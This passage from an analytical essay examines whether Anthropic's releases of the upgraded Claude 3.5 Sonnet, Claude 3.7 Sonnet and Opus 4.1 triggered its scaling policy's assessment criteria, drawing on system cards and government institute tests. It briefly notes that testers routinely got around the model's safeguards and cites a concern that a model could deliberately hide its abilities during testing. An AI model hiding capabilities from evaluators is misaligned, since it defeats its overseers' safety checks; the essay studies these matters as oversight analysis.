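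| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 22 October 2024 | 125 | 24 August 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 357 | 24 August 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 75 | 5 February 2025 |

Whether six months had passed for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison model and starting date. The gap is about four months when measured from the release of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would reach six only if the count began at least 59 days before that release, which is possible if it starts from an early snapshot.

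Well over seven months passed between the release of Claude 3 Opus and 22 October 2024, and counting from an earlier snapshot would only lengthen the gap. Counting from the end of the Opus assessment could shorten it. Anthropic's evaluation report on Opus is dated May 2024, about two months after the model came out. If the assessment ended only with that report, at most 174 days had passed by 22 October, just under six months. Staff may well have finished the tests long before they published the report, in which case the gap was longer. But even with Opus as the baseline, the release dates alone don't prove that six months had passed.

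The choice of baseline matters more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the baseline, the gap is again about four months, and it reaches six months only if the count begins 59 days before that model's release. If Opus was still the baseline, the gap is over six months from any plausible start date, including the end of May 2024.

Claude Opus 4.1 is the easiest case. Anthropic (2025) describes a wide range of tests run on Claude Opus 4 before its release, in line with the company's policy. That makes Opus 4 the natural baseline. The count reaches six months only if it starts at least 106 days before Opus 4 came out. Counting from the release or from the end of the assessment falls well short, so the count would have to start from an assessed snapshot that was already that old at launch. Unless Opus 4 was not the baseline, Opus 4.1 very probably fell short of six months.

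All these counts use the company-wide reading and end on the day the new model was released. If only the finetuning in one model counts, the relevant figure is how long staff had finetuned that model, so none of the intervals in the table can show that a model met the criterion. The 232 days since Claude 3 Opus would then no longer be evidence that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet met it, while Opus 4.1 would still almost certainly not meet it.

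### The three-day lapse

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported a small number of cases in which it had not met "the full letter" of its requirements. In one, it had finished evaluations three days after the old three-month interval ended. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and wrote that the new policy "clarifies the ambiguous definition of the evaluation interval".

Anthropic must have chosen a start date and an end date to know that it was three days late, but it published neither and did not name the model. Three months and three days after the release of Claude 3 Opus is 7 June 2024, a plausible date for finishing tests on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same interval after the release of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet ends on 23 September, an equally plausible date for finishing tests on the upgraded version. An outsider therefore can't work out from Anthropic's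 candid admission how it was counting.

The new text resolved part of the problem. It set a one-month target for completing the tests, so staff no longer have to finish them by the time the interval runs out. If they finished a comprehensive assessment six months and three days after the count began, they would be well within that target. Anthropic also specified calendar time and a fixed baseline.

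But Anthropic didn't say when the count begins. The new wording is also harder to apply than the old in one respect, because "every 3 months" at least describes a repeating interval, while "accumulated" doesn't make clear whose improvements count. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity that had probably caused the lapse, but left others that can decide whether a model needs a comprehensive assessment. It might have noticed them if it had published the two dates behind its three-day figure.

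### Who decides doubtful cases

The Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion to order a comprehensive assessment can only add testing. For example, the officer might order one for a model that had a gain of only 2x but was surprisingly good at virology. If an assessment finds a model just below a threshold, a footnote also allows the officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 safeguards are ready.

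The power to interpret the policy can reduce testing as well as add to it. Anthropic makes the officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the officer's or chief executive's reading prevails where the text is unintentionally ambiguous. The officer cannot waive an assessment once six months have passed, but if a model is close to the six-month limit, the officer can achieve the same effect by counting from a later date.

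The officer's power to interpret the policy has limits. The officer can't read 4x as 5x, because that text isn't ambiguous. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the Board of Directors. But an interpretation doesn't need the Board's approval or a public entry in the changelog, both of which a change to the policy requires. The policy also doesn't specify who decides that an ambiguity was unintentional, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

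The case for this flexibility is that any policy for a fast-moving technology will have gaps, and someone has to fill them before the next amendment. For example, according to Anthropic's first-year review, staff replaced some placeholder tasks in the autonomy tests with what they believed were better ones, although one could read version 1.0 as requiring an amendment first. On that reading, they would have had to keep using the weaker tests until the Board approved a change.

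Outsiders can also misread a policy. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its old autonomy threshold. Another participant in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* checked the appendix and found that Anthropic had offered the tasks there only as examples and placeholders. Stein-Perlman apologised and withdrew the criticism.

His broader objection still holds despite that mistake. He wanted the policy to pass what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be good enough when adopted by companies that care less about the danger. A rule that depends on the judgement of a conscientious officer fails that test. He also complained that, when he compared companies, open wording made it hard to state exactly what Anthropic had committed to. In comments quoted in the same discussion,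 Henry from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, described the new approach as "trust us to handle it appropriately". He was criticising the capability thresholds and safeguards rather than the six-month criterion, but his worry about competitive pressure applies here too, since the executives who interpret the policy also want to release the model.

The argument for flexibility is much stronger for testing methods than for dates. Researchers will learn how to build better evaluations, and a detailed commitment made too early could tie staff to bad ones. Stein-Perlman himself reached a similar view about security measures, though he added that strong versions of such flexible commitments need external auditing. But future research won't show when a six-month period should begin. Anthropic could choose any reasonable starting point and write it down with almost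 no loss in the quality of its tests.

An auditor could also check a date far more easily than a claim about dangerous capabilities. An Anthropic employee in the discussion doubted that any outside body was then able to audit the company's decisions. Someone from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replied that METR was limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity or expertise, especially for light work such as going through a checklist. That kind of work would include confirming when staff saved a snapshot and when they finished testing it.

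## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

Whether the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed a comprehensive assessment depends partly on how Anthropic had treated the original model four months earlier.

### The June 2024 decision

In June 2024, Anthropic judged that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, but not by the 4x in effective compute that would trigger the full evaluation protocol in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It didn't publish the figure, so readers can't tell how close the model came to that threshold. Staff tested the model anyway, partly to improve their methods for more capable models. Anthropic had also made voluntary commitments to test major releases, through the White House, the G7 and the AI summit in Seoul.

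For CBRN weapons, staff ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much it helped non-experts with related tasks. For cyber attacks, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness in a practice system to find hidden text. For autonomy, they checked whether the model could write code that passed preset tests. Staff also used internal techniques to get answers without refusals. Anthropic warned that the results might still underestimate what a version without safety training could do.

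Staff had set a conservative "threshold of concern" in each area to signal that the model was getting close to needing ASL-3. The model stayed below every threshold. If it had exceeded one, a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the heads of the evaluations and outside experts would have decided whether it needed "more intensive evaluations" or stronger safeguards.

If Anthropic was holding more intensive evaluations in reserve, as this plan suggests, the June tests were a screen and not the full process, so Opus was very probably still the baseline in October.

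Anthropic's explanation in June was incomplete, however. It mentioned only the 4x threshold and implied that the policy didn't formally require the tests, but version 1.0 also required tests every three months, and the original 3.5 Sonnet came out 108 days after Opus. Anthropic may have counted the three months from the end of the Opus assessment, or thought that the interval called for something lighter than the full protocol. It didn't publish either explanation, though both would be defensible.

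### What the upgrade added

In October, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented the upgrade as a better model at the same price and speed. The scores come from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published the same day.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% |
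| Anthropic's internal agentic coding test | 38% | 64% | 78% |
| TAU-bench, airline customer service | 34.5% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 (school maths competition) | 7.9% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, five worked examples) | 86.8% | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Compared with the original, the upgrade's odds of success roughly doubled on both coding tests, rose by about a quarter on GPQA Diamond and didn't change on MMLU. Human raters comparing the two models' answers preferred the upgrade's coding only 52% of the time, so the improvement was mainly in long tasks where the model writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes.

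The upgraded model could also use a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, it completed 14.9% of tasks within 15 steps and 22% within 50. People complete about 72%, and the next-best AI system completed under 8%.

Because computer use was a new kind of ability, Anthropic considered whether it made existing safety tests inadequate. It concluded that computer use adds little to CBRN risk unless the model also does well on tests of knowledge and skills. In cyber attacks, computer use could let novices run scripts through a graphical interface, but Anthropic thought that people who needed such help would lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack. Anthropic's autonomy tests measure software engineering, which doesn't depend much on reading a screen. In a separate post on computer use, Anthropic said the feature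 mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has.

Anthropic called this reasoning preliminary, and it is an argument rather than a test result. It is convincing for a model that fails most OSWorld tasks, but would be less convincing for one that could reliably operate laboratory or company software.

Both versions of Sonnet have a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, roughly when their training data ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model announced the same day as the new Sonnet, has a cutoff of July 2024, so Anthropic had newer data but apparently didn't use it for Sonnet. This and the unchanged price and speed suggest that Anthropic made the new Sonnet by further finetuning the pretrained model behind the original.

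This isn't proof, because Anthropic could have pretrained a new model of the same size on the same data with a better method, or continued pretraining on more text from before April 2024. It described the gains in risk-relevant areas as consistent with "improvements in training and elicitation techniques", which fits all of these possibilities.

### Anthropic's safety tests

Anthropic states at the end of the addendum's safety section that the two new models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol described in our Responsible Scaling Policy". A reader who knows the policy might reasonably conclude from the introduction that both had gone through a comprehensive assessment, because it reports "comprehensive testing" of both models for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, in accordance with the policy.

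These two statements are compatible if "comprehensive" has its ordinary meaning and doesn't refer to the process defined in Section 3.2. Anthropic uses the word loosely elsewhere in the addendum, for its checks on everyday harms such as election misinformation and for its review of computer use. The word is therefore weak evidence that the Section 3.2 process took place. Comparing what Anthropic reported with what that section and the next require gives better evidence.

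| Part of a comprehensive assessment | What Anthropic reported in October |
|---|---|
| A map of the threats | "Improved threat models", and reasons why computer use doesn't change them |
| Strong evidence from tests | Tests in all three areas, with a verdict but no scores |
| Elicitation, including tests without safety training | "Stronger elicitation methods", with no mention of safety training |
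| A forecast of further gains | Nothing |
| A Capability Report and a decision by two executives | Nothing |

For the CBRN tests, staff again measured how much the model helped non-experts, and added new comparison data and manual red-teaming. The cyber challenges covered five kinds of attack skill, including breaking encryption and exploiting web applications. Anthropic found the model stronger than its predecessors in every area, but not strong enough in any of them to need ASL-3.

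The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore very probably went through full testing in the everyday sense. It is uncertain whether this was also a comprehensive assessment, because staff could have made the forecast and written the report without Anthropic mentioning either in public.

### The joint test by two governments

Before releasing the model, Anthropic gave access to it to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its British counterpart (UK AISI). The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. In November 2024 they published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a longer technical report.

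US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, using tools such as a command line to work through a task step by step until it finished or ran out of steps. Staff first did trial runs, read the results and fixed problems that might have held the model back. They compared the upgrade with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They had tuned the agents mainly for the two Sonnets, so the comparison between those two is fairer than the comparison with OpenAI's models.

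Several of the cyber results differ by only a task or two:

- UK AISI set 47 challenges and gave each model ten attempts at each. Of the 14 challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the upgrade solved 36% and the original 29%, which is five against four.
- Of the 29 easier challenges, for people with technical skills but no security training, the upgrade solved 90% and the original 82%.
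- US AISI used 40 challenges from public competitions. The upgrade solved 32.5% within ten attempts, and the best of the other models 35%. On a typical single attempt, the upgrade succeeded 26.5% of the time and the original 25.3%, with a standard error of more than six percentage points for each.

UK AISI's staff also gave the upgraded model hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it would need. On one task, it sometimes identified the right weakness, but it couldn't write a working attack even when given the correct strategy and an outline of the code.

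To test software and AI development skills, US AISI asked the models to improve nine machine-learning systems. Scores ran from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. The upgraded model averaged 57% and the best reference model 48%, but the gain over the original wasn't statistically significant. In UK AISI's tests, the upgraded model scored 66% on software tasks, against 64% for the best reference model, and 47% on general reasoning, against 35%.

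The biology results are less informative about the CBRN threshold because US AISI didn't test knowledge of biological weapons and UK AISI withheld its biology findings. US AISI used multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. The upgrade scored well below human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about level with them on tables, and slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. Both institutes also routinely got around the model's safeguards. Similar attacks had worked on other companies' models, which supports Anthropic's rule that a comprehensive assessment must assume refusals can fail.

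US AISI and UK AISI cautioned against using their results to judge whether the model was safe to release. They had limited time, tested a pre-release version and covered a narrow range of tasks. Longer testing with better tools could have revealed greater capabilities.

Their results are useful but incomplete evidence on the compute criterion. They tested the model in risk-relevant areas, as Section 3.1 requires, and found a smaller improvement in cyber skills than Anthropic's coding scores might suggest. But they compared the upgrade with the original Sonnet. If the baseline was Opus, the improvement from Opus in March to the original Sonnet in June also counts, and their tests don't measure it.

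METR also assessed the upgrade, but Anthropic included none of its results in the addendum. In a talk soon after the release, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR showed preliminary results on AI research engineering tasks. The tasks had unusual restrictions so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised solution. For example, one task was to build a language model without division or exponentiation. METR compared the scores with about 44 days of work by human experts.

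### Which version governed the testing

Anthropic released the model on 22 October, under version 2.0, and cited that version in the addendum. Version 2.0 has no transitional rule for models already in testing, so it applied to the release decision.

Most of the testing was probably done before version 2.0 of the policy, which came only seven days before the release. In that version, Anthropic allows about a month to finish a comprehensive assessment and make the decision. The institutes also needed time to run their tests, fix problems and report back.

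The addendum's wording is also ambiguous about which version of the rules Anthropic applied. In version 1.0, Anthropic called its rules on when and how to test the "Evaluation Protocol." Version 2.0 doesn't use the term, but the October addendum does, in almost the same words Anthropic used in June. Anthropic may have been applying the old rule, or applying the new rule and reusing the old language.

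Under version 1.0, the sentence is hard to defend if it covers both triggers. More than four months had passed since the original Sonnet's release, so the three-month interval would have required tests regardless of the gain in effective compute. The sentence makes sense if Anthropic meant only the 4x threshold, as it had in June.

In its first-year review, published on 15 October, Anthropic wrote that some evaluations lacked certain elicitation techniques and that "our internal Capability Report discloses these limitations". So Anthropic had written a Capability Report by then, but it didn't name the model the report covered.

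If the report was about the upgraded Sonnet, Anthropic had done much more of the formal process than it described in the addendum. If it was about the original, the June tests were more formal than they seemed, and the original is a more plausible baseline. The report is slightly more likely to have been about the upgraded model if it covered what the review calls its "most recent evaluations", since in October that phrase fits tests from September better than tests from June, but this is a guess based on a single sentence.

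### Checking the two criteria

In October, Anthropic published neither a compute figure nor the name of the baseline. An outsider can make a rough estimate from the June decision, which implies that the original Sonnet's gain over Opus, K, was below 4.

On the internal coding test, the log-odds of success rose by 1.06 from Opus to the original Sonnet and by 1.76 from Opus to the upgrade, which is 1.65 times as much. If log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as they do on a simple sigmoid curve, and the original Sonnet had K times the effective compute of Opus, then the upgrade had K^1.65 times. The exponent is also 1.65 on GPQA Diamond, and it is 2.15 on SWE-bench Verified.

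If K was 1.5, the upgrade's gain was about 2x on the first two tests and 2.4x on SWE-bench Verified, well below the threshold. If K was 2, the gain was 3.1x on the first two tests, which is below the threshold, and 4.4x on SWE-bench Verified, which is above it. If K was 3, the gains were about 6x and 11x, and the result on any of the three tests was enough to require a comprehensive assessment.

These are general benchmarks, and Anthropic may have finetuned the model especially for coding, so a mix of risk-relevant tests could well give lower figures. The small improvement on the institutes' cyber tests supports this. The estimate also assumes the broad reading of effective compute, which counts later finetuning. On the narrow reading, if the two Sonnets shared a pretrained model, the upgrade had the same gain in effective compute as the original, which Anthropic had put below 4x in June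 under a definition that included finetuning. In that case, the upgrade clearly did not meet the compute criterion.

Anthropic's statement that the upgrade triggered nothing is therefore easy to accept on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, it is believable only if the original Sonnet was well below 4x, or if scores on the risk-relevant tests improved much less than scores on the general ones.

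The six-month criterion is a bigger problem for Anthropic. With Opus as the baseline, six months had probably passed before the release, and Anthropic published no starting date or counting method that would give a shorter period. Staff most likely considered only effective compute, as in the June explanation, even though Anthropic had just published a definition with two criteria.

Even if the criterion was met, Anthropic didn't necessarily break its policy. The six-month rule had been in force for only a week, and the target of about a month for completing an assessment had not run out. Staff had also done most of the testing that an assessment involves, though they may have omitted the forecast and the formal reporting.

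The Responsible Scaling Officer could also have ordered an assessment at his discretion. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief technology officer, held the role until Jared Kaplan took over on 15 October. Anthropic mentioned no such order from either man. It attributed the tests to its commitment to "regular safety testing of all frontier models", which suggests that staff ran them by choice.

The evidence for keeping the upgrade under ASL-2 was therefore much better than the evidence that it was exempt from a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic tested the model widely, and two governments' institutes found only modest progress on most of the dangerous skills they measured. But Anthropic published only one sentence about the exemption, which gave no reason, criterion, figure or baseline. That omission also affects the next release, because if the October tests amounted to a comprehensive assessment,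 even though Anthropic had run them voluntarily, the upgraded Sonnet replaced Opus as the baseline.

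## Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

Anthropic was much clearer about how fully it tested its next model, released on 24 February 2025. Nearly half of the 43 pages of the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* cover tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also describes a Capability Report, an internal critique of it, and a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, none of which it had mentioned in the October addendum. Anthropic doesn't explain why the model needed these tests and reviews.

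### How Anthropic described the duty to test

Anthropic writes in the card that its policy "requires comprehensive safety evaluations prior to releasing frontier models", and names CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy as the areas to cover. Version 2.0 required less. Under Section 3.1, a frontier model that wasn't notably more capable than the baseline needed no further testing unless the officer ordered it. Version 2.0 also allowed Anthropic to test for cyber attacks either before or after deployment.

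Taken literally, the sentence makes a conditional duty unconditional, so no frontier release could be exempt. A writer summarising the policy for customers might well have simplified it this way. At the end of the card, Anthropic says it remains committed to "regular safety testing of all frontier models", the same phrase it used in October for tests that seem to have been voluntary.

The card's reference list dates the policy to September 2023, the date of version 1.0. The entry is probably outdated, since Capability Reports first appeared in version 2.0. But a reader who followed it would check the release against the old three-month interval, and the four months since the previous Sonnet would probably have required testing.

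Anthropic doesn't state elsewhere in the card which criterion applied. The rest of the card has no effective-compute figure, six-month count, named baseline or mention of a preliminary assessment, and the phrase "notably more capable" doesn't appear. The figure 4x does appear, but it refers to how much a human expert sped up a piece of training code. Anthropic compares the model with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, but this is only weak evidence that the upgraded model was the baseline, because staff would naturally compare a new model with its predecessor whatever the formal baseline was.

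Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), a post published on launch day, called the testing a "comprehensive evaluation" and reported heightened capabilities across all domains. It didn't give a criterion for when full testing was due either. Anthropic came closest in the card, where it said the process reflected the difficulty of assessing a model with more of the capabilities relevant to the threshold, but this only explains why the assessment was so thorough.

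### How the assessment worked

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout its training, which it described as a new approach. Staff tested six snapshots: an early version with minimal finetuning, two "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, two release candidates and the final model. They generally repeated all the tests on each snapshot, giving priority to later ones, and used both standard and extended thinking modes where they could.

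Some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so in the Capability Report staff gave the highest score that any variant had achieved. This is cautious because it credits the model with a combination of strengths that no single snapshot had. The public card mostly gives the final model's scores, so the decision makers may have seen higher figures than outsiders did.

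Staff ran the human uplift trials on an earlier snapshot and didn't repeat them on the final model. Instead, they checked that the final model's scores on the automated tests fell within the earlier snapshot's range. This seems a reasonable shortcut, though it depends on automated scores tracking how much a model helps people.

The Frontier Red Team ran the evaluations and wrote the Capability Report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team independently critiqued it. The first results showed what Anthropic called "complex patterns", so the teams went through several more rounds than usual, each challenging the other's assumptions. The American and British governments' AI institutes also tested the model before release, and Anthropic sent its report to both institutes and METR for feedback.

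The published evidence covers nearly everything that Section 3.2 asks for, but it is weakest on CBRN threats other than biological ones. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the two institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it. Section 3.2 allows findings from partners. Anthropic also didn't publish the forecast that the section asks for.

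Even so, this was very probably a comprehensive assessment as the policy defines it, which makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much clearer baseline for later models than either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How large the gain was on the safety tests

Anthropic published enough scores to roughly compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also published the thresholds it had set for several of the tests.

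| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials, average score with the model | "Comparable" | 50% and 57% | 80% indicates ASL-3 |
| Biological weapons questions, answers better than experts' | "Similar" | 17 of 33 | More than 80% (27 of 33) |
| Long-form virology | Not given | 69.7% | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in |
| Software tasks of over an hour | Not given | 23% | 50% |
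| Easy cyber challenges | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 | None |
| Medium cyber challenges | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 | None |
| Public cyber challenges | 14 of 34 | 15 of 34 | None |

In the uplift trials, participants from outside the company scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%, so the uplift was about 2.1x in both groups. Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8x in a realistic trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5x or more would add significant risk. Scores varied widely, and one employee scored 91%, but no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

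The 2.1x compares people who had the model with people who didn't, so it is unrelated to the 4x in Section 3.1, which compares the effective compute of a new model and an old one. Anthropic's judgment that the results were comparable to those of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better guide to how much the new model improved. If the older model helped people about as much, this test shows little or no improvement.

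The virology score, 69.7%, is the most worrying in absolute terms because it falls between the two marks. Anthropic concluded that this test alone could neither rule ASL-3 out nor in. But the company gave no score for the earlier model, so outsiders can't use this result to answer the preliminary question.

On the cyber tests, the new model solved four more of Anthropic's 36 challenges and one more of the 34 public ones. On research engineering tasks, Anthropic found a very mild improvement, within the noise. These differences are small for a model that Anthropic described as better in all domains. Some of the biology tests were also no longer informative. Both models beat the human baseline on a virology quiz with images, and Anthropic considered a set of laboratory-skills questions saturated.

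Anthropic reported that the experts who questioned the models directly found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps, made fewer mistakes in critical ones and could sustain longer interactions. It still made errors that the experts thought would have prevented real-world success.

### Why extended thinking is a hard case

In extended thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers, up to a limit the user sets. Anthropic trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to good results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model, as Willison noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), and it cost the same as the previous Sonnet.

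A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without meeting either criterion. On the narrow reading, the compute criterion covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterward. The six-month criterion covers later training, but it depends only on the number of months, regardless of how much the model improved.

It's also unclear how much thinking to allow when measuring the gain. A system prompt sets the limit, so changing an instruction changes how well the same weights perform. This looks more like elicitation than training. Anthropic reported that accuracy on maths questions rose with the logarithm of the amount of thinking. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the model reached 84.8% when staff gave it up to 64,000 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or part of one), used computing power equivalent to 256 attempts, and had a second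 model pick the best answer. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% without such help. Users couldn't run the new model in this way, but a well-resourced attacker with stolen weights might. Section 3.2 includes an instruction to take such attackers into account, but Section 3.1 doesn't.

Leaving reinforcement learning out of the compute measure may have been a smaller problem than it looks. The compute criterion concerns risk-relevant domains, and thinking helped little in biology. Graders of the weapons questions found that thinking often didn't seem to improve the answers, and longer thinking raised the score on only one of the four laboratory-skills tests. If reinforcement learning had improved mainly maths and coding, the measure would have missed little of the biological risk. It might have missed more of the risk that a model could automate AI research, where coding matters most.

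Besides reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably had some new pretraining, which counts on either reading. Anthropic trained it on internet data up to November 2024, while the previous Sonnet's knowledge stopped in April. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, described it in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* as an upgrade to the underlying model combined with the move to optional reasoning. This weakens Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training, which assumed that such training was the only difference between the two Sonnets.

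### Which criterion could have required the assessment

Outside estimates of training compute allow a rough check of the narrow reading. Epoch AI estimates that training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the raw amounts were about the same. It inferred the first figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It based the second on comments from Anthropic that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and gives a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26.

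Better algorithms would have contributed a gain of about 1.7x, since the two models' knowledge cutoffs are about six months apart and Anthropic's policy uses a rate of 2.8x a year. Multiplying that by the ratio of raw compute gives a total gain of 1.6x, or 4.6x at the top of Epoch AI's range. With the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the baseline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore probably didn't meet the compute criterion on the narrow reading, though an outsider can't rule it out.

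On the broad reading, whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed full safety testing depends on how the test results are weighted, and outsiders don't know how Anthropic weights them. A tenfold gain on general benchmarks would easily be enough to require full testing, but the cyber and biology results suggest a much smaller gain.

The six-month criterion doesn't help much with this baseline, since only about four months had passed since the previous release.

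If the October tests weren't a comprehensive assessment, Claude 3 Opus was still the baseline, and the conclusion changes. Epoch AI estimates that Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, so raw compute had roughly doubled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly a year of algorithmic progress would bring the gain to almost 6x, even on the narrow reading.

| Baseline | Compute, narrow reading | Compute, broad reading | Six months, company-wide reading |
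|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Probably not met (about 1.6x) | Uncertain | Probably not met |
| Claude 3 Opus | Probably met (about 6x) | Very probably met | Met |

The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a less likely baseline, but it had come out eight months earlier, so the six-month criterion would probably still have been met.

The remaining possibility is that Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, ordered the assessment at his discretion. He would have had a very good reason, since this was Anthropic's first reasoning model and he couldn't know in advance whether the new training would affect dangerous skills. In the card, however, Anthropic says only that the officer oversees the process and makes the final decision with the chief executive.

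The most likely explanation may be that staff treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a major release that would get the full process, without formally working through Section 3.1. The sentence about "frontier models" fits this, and so does the timing, because testing began on an early snapshot before anyone could know how capable the finished model would be. But Anthropic could already have had an effective-compute figure from pretraining, so the early start doesn't prove that staff skipped the preliminary assessment.

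Anthropic had promised to try to resolve ambiguities in the next update to the policy, but it didn't clarify either criterion in version 2.1, which it published five weeks after the release. If staff were going to test the model fully in any case, perhaps nobody had yet needed to decide whether reinforcement learning counts towards effective compute.

### The warning about the next model

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the capability thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate. In the system card, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It said it was speeding up work on monitoring and on classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests and answers).

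Anthropic acted on the warning. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the launch to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it wanted to start finding and fixing their faults. Claude Opus 4 came out under those protections three months later. The same report compares Opus 4's dangerous capabilities with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

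The assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a good argument for thoroughly testing even models that turn out to be safe enough. A short preliminary comparison might have shown only that the model was a little better than its predecessor. The fuller assessment showed how close both models were to the thresholds, which a relative measure can't do.

Outside reaction was largely favourable. Mowshowitz called the safety work world-class and thought Anthropic was trying substantially harder than other developers. He wanted those developers to copy its practice of testing several snapshots and using the highest score. He was less comfortable with the results, because the uplift figure was not far below Anthropic's limit and he worried that participants had used weaker supporting software than people would soon have.

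Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, approved of testing the model during training. If a developer waits until a model is very capable before testing it, the model could deliberately hide its abilities in the first round of tests. Others focused on the ASL-3 warning. Luca Righetti pointed out that OpenAI had given a similar warning about its own next models, and praised both companies for sharing their results.

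Neither Mowshowitz nor the commentators he quotes asked which criterion had made the assessment necessary. The system card was long and full of results, so it was easy to overlook that it gave no reason for running the tests.

### Whether the missing reason matters

Anthropic was arguably right not to care whether the model needed a comprehensive assessment. Once staff had done the assessment, knowing whether it was required wouldn't make the model any safer, and testing more than the rules require is a safer mistake than testing less. Anthropic had also lengthened its testing interval to make room for better evaluations, so it would be perverse to criticise it for putting its effort into the tests.

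I would accept all of this if the decision affected only one model. But Anthropic was going to apply the same two criteria to later releases, some of them upgrades made largely by further reinforcement learning. If it released such an upgrade three months after a comprehensive assessment, with far better scores but no new pretraining, whether the upgrade needed full testing would depend on how the company had previously interpreted the compute criterion.

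Each possible reason for testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have set a different precedent. If Anthropic had said that the model passed the 4x threshold because of reinforcement learning, the later upgrade would probably have needed a comprehensive assessment too. If it had said that six months had passed since the assessment of Claude 3 Opus, outsiders would have learned that the October tests didn't reset the baseline, but nothing about reinforcement learning. If Kaplan had ordered the assessment, both criteria would have remained unclear, but outsiders would have learned that he was willing to use his discretion for a new kind of training.

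An effective-compute figure would have been useful even without a stated reason. Outsiders could have compared it with the published scores to learn roughly how much scores improve with a 2x or 5x gain on Anthropic's measure. They could then have judged whether a later claim that a model was below 4x was plausible.

Anthropic could easily have stated the criterion and the baseline in a sentence, since it published numerical marks for several of its dangerous-capability tests, where the details are sometimes sensitive. It also had less reason than usual to favour one interpretation of Section 3.1 over another, because it had already done the testing and no interpretation could have delayed the release.

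## Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025

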